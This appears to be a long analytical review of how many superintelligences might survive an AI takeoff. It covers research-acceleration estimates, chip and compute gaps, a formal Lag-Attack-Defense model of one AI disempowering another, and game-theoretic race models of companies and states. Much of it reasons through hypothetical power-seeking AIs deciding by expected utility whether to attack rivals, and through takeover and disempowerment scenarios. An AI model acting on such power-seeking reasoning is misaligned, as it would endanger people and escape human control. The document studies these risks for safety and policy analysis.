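Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The paper sets the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year. It puts the effect of algorithms on AI ability at about 6.5, based on how a model's score rises with the computing power used to train it. The remaining term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. In the paper's units, a model that scores one point higher on Epoch's index would have to make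 research about 15% more productive.

The actual productivity gain per point seems to be lower than 15%. Between early 2025 and spring 2026, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose by 16 points, and engineers said at the end of this period that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no benefit at the start, a fourfold gain works out at 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, though they also think the effect per point is growing.

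The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of ten times. With the higher figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is below the 9% estimate. Resources for research may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold again. They describe the calculation as very rough.

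A test by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, gives another reason for doubt. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR had six AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already made 33 times faster. Each AI could spend up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. METR estimated that human experts had needed about $2,500 worth of work for each further 1% gain, so $10,000 of their work might have produced about 4%. The task was hard because people had already found the easy improvements. But the same may be true of a leading company's own training methods, in which case its AIs would face the same difficulty.

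Leads could still widen suddenly. Cunningham and one of his co-authors, Parker Whitfill, wrote in a note published by METR (2026), where both work, that they could not exclude a long and rapid acceleration. They found no overwhelming evidence that a shortage of data, chips or anything else would stop one early. The note gives their own view, not necessarily METR's. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that research can enter a self-amplifying state before any acceleration is visible, so steady scores are weak evidence that it hasn't.

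A lead can also widen without self-sustaining acceleration, because the first jump in speed from automation could be enough. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill into large differences in power. They think the acceleration would probably come first in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. A company could then be far ahead in those fields but have only a small advantage in politics or manufacturing.

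### Chips, money and electricity

Few organisations can afford to compete with the leading AI developers. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out, according to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). High costs keep newcomers out, but they don't determine which existing developer will win.

How much an advantage in chips matters depends on what limits AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AIs doing research need as many experiments as human researchers do, a rival that steals the leader's ideas will still need the chips to develop them further. But if better reasoning can replace many experiments, ideas matter more, and a leak could close most of the gap.

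So far, developers with fewer chips have been able to follow the leaders with some delay. Epoch estimates that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. Epoch marks its estimate of GPT-5's computing power as speculative, and Moonshot benefited from better methods discovered in the meantime. Still, American limits on chip exports seem to have delayed Chinese developers but not stopped them.

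Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If electricity and building permits become the main constraints, the richest company may be unable to turn its money into a larger lead.

### Agreements between rivals

Rivals could also become a single power through an agreement they can enforce. The White House accord with AI companies and the AI dialogue between the United States and China, both from the autumn of 2026, are steps towards coordination, but promises and talks alone do not change the number of powers.

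Anthropic has called for a stronger measure, a global mechanism to slow or pause advanced AI development and verify that everyone complies. Verification would reveal violations, but the parties would still need a way to stop them.

A weaker agreement that slowed only the leaders would give followers time to catch up, making a multipolar outcome more likely. If it slowed everyone equally, the current ranking of developers would last longer, but the leader would have less chance to turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one.

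### From present gaps to the period after takeoff

The same gaps could lead to different outcomes depending on the speed of takeoff. In Bostrom's example, an AI needs three months to get from the crossover to superintelligence. An American project with a seven-month lead over China would finish before its Chinese rival reached the crossover. If two American companies were three months apart, the leader would finish at about the time the other reached the crossover. If that stage took a year, neither lead would be long enough for the leader to finish before its rival reached the crossover.

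Since GPT-4, several companies have repeatedly reached the same level within months of each other, and Meta and the Chinese developers have shown that catching up is possible. This suggests that no developer is already far ahead of the others, unless one has hidden most of its progress. For one project to dominate, something would have to break this pattern, such as a sudden advance from automated research, a merger or a government takeover.

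Benchmark scores can't show how likely such a break is, because they only compare models on tests. Control after takeoff would also depend on factories, weapons, secrecy and the willingness to use them. Even perfect measurements of every private model wouldn't show whether the second-best AI could defend itself against the best.

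## Attack, defence and lag: a formal model of how many superintelligences survive

Whether the second-best AI survives depends on a race between the best AI's attack and the second-best AI's defence. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this race formally in their draft *The Polarity Problem*. They ask how likely a unipolar outcome is, given that at least one AI plans strategically and seeks power.

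The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* (2023) dates the draft to 23 May 2023. No later version seems to have appeared. The Center's undated profile *Simon Goldstein* lists the draft without a journal but marks another paper by the same pair as published.

### The condition for a single survivor

The Lag-Attack-Defense model has two AIs and four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it pursues its goals on its own and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
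- Lag time (LT) is the gap between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long an AI needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a party with no defence in place. A completed defence always stops an attack. Takeoff in this sense can end before an AI is superintelligent, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect any survivor to improve itself until it becomes superintelligent.

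In the simplest version, the first AI attacks as soon as it can and the second defends itself as soon as it can. Both know which of them is first. They meet only once, neither knows what the other has chosen, and they can't bargain.

Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, its attack comes at TT + AT. The second AI starts later, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The outcome is unipolar if the attack comes first:

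TT + AT < LT + TT + DT.

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels:

AT < LT + DT.

This condition favours the attacker. A second AI that can defend itself exactly as fast as the first can attack still loses, because it starts later. To survive, its defence has to take less time than the attack, by more than the lag.

The cancellation also contradicts Bostrom, in whose example the effect of a six-month lead depended on whether the slow part of the takeoff came early or late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of the takeoff changes neither the lag nor the time needed to attack or defend. But Bostrom's argument was about how much more capable the leader would be, and in their model a finished defence holds against an attacker of any ability. They accept that the shape of the takeoff would matter if greater ability made an attack more likely to succeed.

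Takeoff time cancels out only if both AIs take equally long. If they don't, the second AI's delay is LT plus its own takeoff time minus the leader's. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead, but its developers spend four months longer on testing before they let it act. The leader then becomes able to attack a month after the second AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention the possibility of an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with making an AI safe. Such a tax could let a less careful follower strike first.

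The speed of AI progress can also affect the result through AT and DT, since a more capable AI would probably attack and defend faster. In one of the draft's examples, AT is 100, DT is 50 and LT is 51, so the leader wins, because its attack takes 100 and the second AI's defence is ready after 101. If a shortage of resources makes attack and defence both take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 and the defence is ready after 126, so the second AI survives. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest limiting the resources that AIs can use. Conversely, if AIs become much faster at both attack and defence but the lag stays the same, the leader is more likely to win. Limiting resources doesn't help the second AI if defence takes longer than attack, because then the leader wins with any lag.

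### From times to probabilities

Nobody knows how long any of these steps would take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways of turning guesses into a probability. One uses only the order of the three times. The leader always wins if LT is longer than AT, because its attack comes before the second AI finishes its takeoff. It also wins if DT is longer than AT. The leader therefore always wins in four of the six possible orders. The probabilities below are the draft's illustration for someone who expects a lag of months and expects attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack.

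| Order, longest first | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LT > AT > DT | 0.70 | Unipolar |
| LT > DT > AT | 0.20 | Unipolar |
| DT > AT > LT | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| DT > LT > AT | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| AT > LT > DT | 0.04 | Unipolar only if LT + DT is longer than AT |
| AT > DT > LT | 0.04 | Unipolar only if LT + DT is longer than AT |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound on the probability of a unipolar outcome, since some of the remaining 0.08 may also be unipolar. The inputs are examples, so this isn't a forecast. The three orders in which the lag is longer than the attack time account for 0.91 of the total, so the result follows almost entirely from the assumption that the lag lasts months and an attack takes days.

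The lags of 2025 and 2026 were weeks or months long. If they stay that way, the outcome depends largely on whether an AI could permanently disable its rival within that time. This is easier to imagine if the rival runs in known data centres than if the attacker first has to build factories and an army.

The other method gives each time a probability distribution, and the draft's worked example uses a normal distribution for all three. LT has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation (SD) of 3, AT has a mean of 30 and an SD of 3, and DT has a mean of 3 and an SD of 1. The draft gives no units, but days are a natural reading. The leader wins if the margin, LT + DT − AT, is above zero.

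The mean margin is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12. If the three times are independent, their variances add up to 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the margin has an SD of √19, or about 4.4. Zero is then about 2.75 SDs above the mean, and the probability of a unipolar outcome is about 0.003. Changing only the mean lag gives the following results:

| Mean lag (days) | Mean margin | Probability of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|
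| 15 | −12 | 0.003 |
| 20 | −7 | 0.05 |
| 27 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 34 | +7 | 0.95 |
| 39 | +12 | 0.997 |

Twelve extra days of lag turn a near-certain multipolar outcome into an even chance of either outcome, and another twelve make a unipolar outcome almost certain. The change is abrupt because the SDs are small, but nobody could predict to within a few days how long an unprecedented kind of attack would take. If the SDs for lag and attack time were 10 days instead of 3, a mean lag of 15 days would give a unipolar probability of about 0.20, nearly 70 times the original figure. Inputs that reflected this uncertainty would have wide distributions and give a much less extreme answer than either of the draft's examples.

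### Would the leader attack?

An AI that could win might still decide not to try. In a second version of the model, each AI chooses the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Let *V* be the value the leader places on winning, *F* the value of a failed attack, *N* the value of not attacking, and *p* its own estimate of the chance that it would win. It attacks if

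*pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect *V* to be much higher than *N*, because a surviving rival can obstruct the leader and might later overtake it and attack. They expect *F* to be somewhat lower than *N*, since a failed attack wastes resources and may lead to retaliation or a loss of trade. A leader that puts its chance of winning at 0.92 would hold back only if it stood to lose at least 11.5 times as much from failure as it would gain from victory. At a chance of 0.5, it holds back once the potential loss is as large as the potential gain.

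The second AI almost always defends itself, because even a small chance of finishing in time is better than permanent defeat. This assumes that it gives up little by defending itself compared with what is at stake. If the second AI defends itself, letting the leader choose whether to attack can only lower the probability of a unipolar outcome, since the leader must both choose to attack and be fast enough.

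In this version, developers could discourage an attack in several ways. They could make it harder for AIs to learn about each other's abilities, so that the leader is less sure of winning. They could build AIs that gain little from total control, for example because they care much less about the distant future than about the near future. Or they could make a failed attack worse for the attacker, for instance by making AIs depend on trade with each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think such measures may be more feasible than changing the lag or the attack and defence times directly. Secrecy could backfire if the AIs were able to bargain, because rivals who don't know each other's strength find it harder to agree on terms.

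**Either AI can attack.** The draft next lets both AIs choose between attacking, defending and pursuing other goals. If the leader spends its time on defence, the follower can defeat it only if defence takes longer than attack and the lag combined (AT + LT < DT). A follower that prepares an attack also risks being defenceless when the leader strikes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader would still attack and the follower would still defend.

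Their reason is that the worst result of attacking, a failed attack, is about as good for the leader as the best result of defending. But this is true only because the AIs meet once. In a longer contest, the follower could strike back at a leader that had spent its time on a failed attack and had no defence, so defending would be more attractive to the leader than the draft suggests.

**Neither AI knows which of them is ahead.** This may be realistic, since companies keep their best models private for weeks or months. In the draft's example, an AI knows that the gap is six months but thinks it equally likely to be ahead or behind. Suppose an attack takes four months and a defence takes one. If the AI is ahead, it wins, because its attack finishes in four months and the rival's defence isn't ready until month seven (6 + 1). If it is behind, the rival strikes first. The AI can no longer be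 confident of winning, and it has to worry about being attacked. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that both changes make defence more attractive and so favour a multipolar outcome.

With these numbers, however, defence would not help an AI that was six months behind, because its defence would be ready three months after the rival's attack. An AI that expects its rival to attack loses whatever it does if it is behind, but wins outright by attacking if it is ahead. So attacking is the better choice even though it doesn't know its position. Uncertainty restrains an AI only to the extent that it thinks it could defend itself in time if it were behind, for example because an attack takes a year. If attack is much faster than defence, two AIs that don't know which of them is ahead both have reason to attack.

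**More than two AIs compete.** To be the only survivor, the leader has to beat every rival, so each rival adds another condition of the form AT < LT + DT. The leader also has to divide its resources among several attacks, which slows each attack. Every AI faces more possible attackers, which gives it another reason to defend itself.

If a leader has an independent 0.92 chance of beating each of five rivals, its chance of beating them all is about 0.66. In practice, the chances are unlikely to be independent. A leader fast enough to beat its closest rival would probably beat those further behind, and rivals running similar software might all share a security flaw. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making AIs more varied, so that an attacker has to plan separately for each. An attack could also disable only some rivals, which would reduce the number of powers without producing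 a unipolar outcome.

### Is attack faster than defence?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that defence would take longer than attack, which would guarantee a unipolar outcome if the leader attacked. They draw on cybersecurity research because AIs might fight mainly by breaking into each other's computers. Suppose the attacker and the defender each have enough resources to find one flaw in the defender's system. The defender is safe only if both find the same flaw, which is unlikely in a system with many flaws.

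More resources can reverse this advantage, as Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in a 2019 article that the draft cites. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *q*. The attacker can then expect to find 100 × *q* × (1 − *q*) flaws that the defender has missed, which is about 1 if *q* is 1%, 25 if *q* is 50%, and 0.1 if *q* is 99.9%. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. Two AIs with similar training might tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender sooner.

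The draft also assumes that if offence has the advantage, in the sense that extra investment helps the attacker more, then DT is longer than AT. This doesn't follow, because extra investment could speed up attacks more than defences and still leave attacks slower.

Evidence from 2026 is consistent with both stages of the calculation. The number of disclosed software flaws jumped that June. If early access to Claude Mythos Preview caused much of the jump, defenders with such access can find flaws very quickly, but an attacker with the same access could have found them too. Counts of disclosed flaws don't measure how long it takes to repair the affected systems.

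Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay whose author has ties to OpenAI and Harvard, argues that AI will probably help defenders more than attackers, though attackers may gain in the short run if they adopt it earlier. Software is insecure partly because companies earn more from new features than from fixing flaws, and partly because hospitals, city governments and other small institutions can't afford staff to install every update. AI could make fixes cheap and give even a small charity a round-the-clock security team. Eventually, it could help programmers prove mathematically that important software lacks certain kinds of flaws.

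This is an informed opinion, not a measurement, and it concerns a different contest from the model's. The essay is mostly about ordinary attackers against a society whose defenders have good AI. It argues that defence could win in many areas if responsible actors have more computing power than malicious ones. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the attacker is the more advanced side. Windows on Theory also points out that a much more intelligent player could predict its opponent's strategy and use moves that the opponent doesn't know exist. That is a reason to expect a follower's defence against a more capable leader to fail.

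The short run may matter most here as well. If takeoff happens while attackers still have the advantage, it won't help that defenders would have gained it a few years later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving defenders a head start by having people find and repair flaws in AI systems before takeoff, perhaps with the help of AI. This would shorten DT and make it harder for a misaligned AI to disempower people.

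Attacks outside computer networks might take longer. Windows on Theory notes that using chemical, biological or nuclear weapons requires materials, equipment and a way to avoid detection, as well as knowledge. It expresses less certainty about whether offence or defence has the advantage there, especially with biological weapons. A leader that could disable its rival only by physical means would have a longer AT, but the rival might also need longer to protect its data centres and power supply.

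### Testing the assumptions

The probabilities in the draft apply only if a power-seeking AI exists. The usual reason to expect one is that power is useful for almost any goal. Some philosophers think the arguments for this idea are too weak to show that AIs would try to disempower everyone else. If there were only an even chance that the leading AI had such ambitions, the 0.92 in the example would fall to 0.46. An AI without ambitions of its own could still attack if a company or state ordered it to, but then AT would include the time its owners needed to decide.

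The model also leaves out human governments. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't think it suits a conflict between AIs and humanity, because there is no natural way to define a lag or a takeoff time for people and such a conflict would be more like a conventional war. So when one AI defeats the only other AI, the outcome is unipolar only if the winner can also override every state.

The assumption that AIs can't bargain makes attacks more likely. The draft defends it by arguing that rivals would have reasons to misrepresent their strength and to break their agreements. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* later applied similar reasoning to war between AIs and people. If the leader could gain a lot from trade and had a reason to keep its word, bargaining would make a multipolar outcome more likely.

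Another simplification is that the two AIs meet only once. A real leader could attack again after a failure, perhaps with better methods. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the leader would have about a 65% chance of winning at least once in ten attempts. The second AI would be more likely to survive if it caught up with the leader between attacks, for example because the leader had reached the limits of what software improvements could achieve.

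Finally, a real attack would not be certain to succeed against an unprepared rival or certain to fail against a prepared one. Economists who study conflict use formulas that turn each side's resources into a probability of winning. The draft mentions two of them as possible extensions, where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the amounts of computing power that the leader and the follower spend on the conflict:

- In the ratio form, the leader wins with probability *C*₁^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*). The higher *m* is, the more a given ratio favours the stronger side.
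- In the difference form, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*C*₂ − *C*₁))). The higher *k* is, the more a given difference favours the stronger side.

In the ratio form, a leader with twice the follower's resources wins about 67% of the time if *m* is 1, and about 97% if *m* is 5. These figures don't change if both sides become ten times as strong. In the difference form with *k* equal to 1, a leader with 2 units against 1 wins about 73% of the time, but one with 20 against 10 is almost certain to win.

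The choice of formula matters a great deal in a takeoff. If both AIs grow exponentially along the same path, a fixed lag keeps the ratio between them constant while the difference keeps growing. Waiting therefore doesn't change the leader's chances in the ratio form but makes victory nearly certain in the difference form. If growth accelerates, the leader's chances improve in both forms until the leader reaches some limit. Bostrom's concern with the shape of the takeoff is justified under either formula. It is unclear which, if either, would describe a conflict between superintelligent AIs.

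### Would several AIs be safer for humanity?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a multipolar outcome would probably be safer for people. In their thought experiment, each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. A unipolar outcome gives humanity a 10% chance of an aligned ruler. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be aligned, and these could advocate for humanity. People might also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do in world politics.

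The argument requires the AIs' alignment to be largely independent. If each of ten AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 50 AIs, it is more than 99%. But developers use similar methods and learn from each other's research, so a mistake in one project is likely to occur in others. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the AIs are aligned and a 90% chance that none are. Humanity then has the same odds of getting an aligned AI as it would with only one, and it also faces the danger of war between the AIs.

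More varied AIs would make the outcomes more independent, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that variety could also make it harder to use one alignment method for all of them, so the 10% might become 5%. They have a similar worry about increasing the number of AI projects, which would shorten the lag between them but also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AIs, or to detect and disable them.

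Even with full independence, the expected share of power held by aligned AIs is 10% whether there is one dominant AI or many. The multipolar outcome is better only if a certain tenth of the power is worth more than a one-in-ten chance of all of it. That is plausible if the goal is for some humans to survive, since a small protected territory might be enough. It is less plausible if the AIs holding the other 90% can attack that territory, or if what they do with their share matters as much as what happens to people. Relying on coalitions is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the model, in which AIs can't avoid conflict by bargaining.

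On the other hand, the thought experiment may be too favourable to the unipolar case. It treats the winner as a random AI, but in the model the winner chose to attack. An aligned AI might refuse to attack, or an alignment tax might make it slower. The chance that the sole survivor is aligned would then be below 10%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hold their view tentatively. They acknowledge that long wars between AIs could make people "civilian casualties", and that if such wars are likely enough, gambling on a single AI might be safer. They include extreme suffering among the dangers that could reverse their judgement, and say that readers who think unipolar outcomes are safer should reverse their recommendations.

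### The aftermath of a failed attack

A multipolar outcome can mean that the leader never attacked or that it attacked and failed. In the simplest version of the model, the leader always attacks, so every multipolar outcome follows a failed attempt to destroy the second AI. In the worked example with a unipolar probability of 0.003, the other 0.997 is therefore the probability that one AI tries to destroy another and both survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that such AIs would remain adversaries, but they count this outcome as multipolar just as they count peace.

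For s-risks, the difference is important. Two AIs with a history of attempted destruction have more reason to threaten each other, and to prepare to carry out their threats, than two that have always traded. Measures that reduce the probability of a unipolar outcome by the same amount can therefore have very different effects, as these invented figures show:

| Case | Leader attacks | Attack succeeds, if made | Unipolar | Hostile rivals after a failed attack | No attack |
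|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Stronger defence | 50% | 30% | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Weaker motive to attack | 25% | 60% | 15% | 10% | 75% |

Both measures halve the probability of a unipolar outcome. Stronger defence raises the probability of hostile rivals from 20% to 35%, while a weaker motive to attack lowers it to 10%. A leader that knew about the stronger defence might attack less often, which would shrink this difference, but the defence would not deter a leader that underestimated it.

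The draft recommends making failure worse for the attacker, which has mixed effects. An AI that expected to lose valuable trade would be less likely to attack, and if it attacked anyway, the main result would be a poorer world. The draft also mentions long, destructive warfare as a possible deterrent. That might prevent more attacks, but if one happened and failed, the war that followed would be a disaster.

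## Models of racing companies and states

The choices people make when building AI affect how safe it is and who is ahead when takeoff begins. Game theorists and foreign-policy researchers have modelled these choices. In most of their models, a company or state gains a lot by being ahead, but everyone loses if the leading AI goes wrong.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

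A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The remaining quantity, μ, sets how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If μ is 2, differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the advantage a team gets from dropping all its precautions.

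Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's victory. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. In a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the gain and the loss are equal:

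ε*se*/μ = ε/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

If μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum, the teams in a two-team race take full precautions. In a five-team race, they choose a safety level of only 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead, Δ. To catch up, the second team would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's. The leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, the highest level at which catching up isn't worth the extra risk to the second team. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can take full precautions and still win.

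There is also an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability. When μ is 2, the formulas for the three cases give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

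More enmity makes a disaster more likely in this model. More teams usually do too, but they can reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. When μ is 10 and enmity is at its maximum, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

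Surprisingly, the race model is safest when developers know nothing about anyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers in 2013 were close to that state, because nobody could tell how hard AI would be to build. Developers now see each other's public AI models, and the best are often only weeks apart. This is closer to the most dangerous case in the race model, where everyone's capability is known and the leader's margin is small.

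This is a problem for anyone who wants a multipolar outcome. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein considered increasing the number of AI projects to shorten the lag between them, but here more projects usually make a disaster more likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed.

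*Racing to the Precipice* can't show how likely a unipolar outcome is, because it assumes that the first AI will be so powerful that only the winner of the race matters.

### When rivals hold back

Each team in the 2013 model makes one choice and can't react to the others. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. A disaster can happen only when the better AI exceeds the limit of what safety research can handle. The risk then depends on how far past the limit that AI is, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

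Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing. In pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader advances to a chosen distance past the safety limit and then waits. Once the firms are level with each other and with the safety limit, both advance only as fast as safety research does.

If the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are possible, and what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. For two firms that start level at the safety limit, pacing is at least as profitable as racing when

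effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as bad for the firms as the real, changing risk does. *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when both race. If profits grow by 10% a year and safety research advances at half of full speed, pacing becomes better for both firms once the effective hazard reaches 5% a year. They may still race above that level, because a firm that pauses alone falls behind.

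*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same three ranges in a simpler game, where each developer is either always safe or always unsafe. If unsafe development has less than about a 52% chance of making a developer lose everything, the only equilibrium is for everyone to be unsafe. Above 92%, the only equilibrium is for everyone to be safe. The thresholds are so high because an unsafe developer with a safe rival earns about twice as much as it would if both were safe, provided it doesn't lose everything.

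Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes racing more tempting, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues conclude about information. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build up a lead before its rival responds. The longer it can do this, the more tempting it is to stop holding back. Teams in the 2013 model can use information about their rivals only to decide how many corners to cut, while firms in the 2026 model can also use it to check that a rival is holding back. The later model seems closer to the present situation, in which companies can adjust their plans every few weeks but also use new AI models internally before releasing them.

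Pacing also favours a multipolar outcome, since the follower keeps racing while the leader waits. But neither firm in the model can eliminate the other. If a large enough lead gave permanent control, the leader would be much more tempted to stop waiting.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Two other models support the idea that fear of a shared disaster could restrain states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a superpower's own interest, depending mainly on how bad it would be to lose control of the AI. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a model of the race to include accumulating dangers such as misuse and misalignment, and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation. But governments would act on the risk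 they believe in, so a leader who thinks the danger is small will race even if it is large.

### Superpowers and middle powers

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, considers what happens if states fail to set up any international mechanism to prevent dangerous AI. The paper focuses on rapid progress. It assumes that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, one factor determines every strategically important ability: how good a state's best AI is at AI research. The best AI then improves fastest, so the leader's advantage keeps growing until it is decisive. Superpowers see this coming and race, with heavy state support. The paper derives three possible outcomes:

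- One superpower achieves permanent dominance over everyone else.
- A superpower that is about to lose attacks the leader's AI programme, which starts a war between major powers.
- People lose control of the AI, and humanity becomes extinct or permanently loses its power.

War is likely if the trailing state can tell that it is losing. If AI progress is predictable, or the leader fails to hide its programme, the trailing state will know that it is going to be defeated while it can still act to prevent it. The leader therefore has a strong reason to keep its programme secret, and secrecy would make the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model harder to sustain.

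Middle powers have few options. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold equipment or chips, but Amadori and colleagues expect superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but a threat to use them would be hard to make credible. It would be unclear exactly which step in AI research would trigger a strike, and there would be no milder response to try first.

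In the remaining strategy, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes the superpower wins. For the wager to succeed, the superpower has to finish first, keep control of its AI and avoid a major war. If each of these had an independent 50% chance, the wager would succeed one time in eight. Even then, the middle power could not stop the superpower from ignoring its sovereignty. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a follow-up by the same group, proposes that middle powers form a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence without waiting for the superpowers to cooperate.

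The weakest assumption is that the leader's advantage can only grow. If followers can catch up, for instance by copying the leader's discoveries, a lasting balance between superpowers becomes a fourth possible outcome. The paper discusses AI progress that levels off early, but in less detail. It warns that weaker AI could still undermine nuclear deterrence, concentrate wealth and power, and enable manipulation on a huge scale. War also leaves open whether one AI or several will dominate. It might destroy both AI programmes, after which the race could restart, or leave the attacker in front.

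A leader in AI would also find it hard to dominate a state with nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that a decisive advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation to a level the leader could accept, which is technically very demanding. But a rival might attack because it feared such an advantage, even if the leader could never have achieved it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the size of the gap matters more than who reaches superintelligence first. If Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would probably not lose its power, even if the United States reached superintelligence a week earlier.

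### The odds of trying for dominance

An online essay, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, puts probabilities on similar outcomes. Its author thinks the leading project has a 2/3 chance of trying for a unipolar outcome and a 1/3 chance of trying for a multipolar one. The unipolar attempt has a 1/4 chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or loses its power. The multipolar attempt has a 3/4 chance. Multiplying these gives

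unipolar outcome: 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 17%

multipolar outcome: 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25%

existential catastrophe: the remaining 58%.

The unipolar attempt is more dangerous in the author's view because racing leaves little time for safety work and because a few people with complete power might misuse it. These are reasons for the direction of the difference, but the numbers themselves are personal judgements. Changing them has a large effect (the first row is the original estimate):

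| Chance of a unipolar attempt | Chance it avoids catastrophe | Chance a multipolar attempt avoids catastrophe | Unipolar | Multipolar | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 8% | 50% | 42% |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 33% | 25% | 42% |
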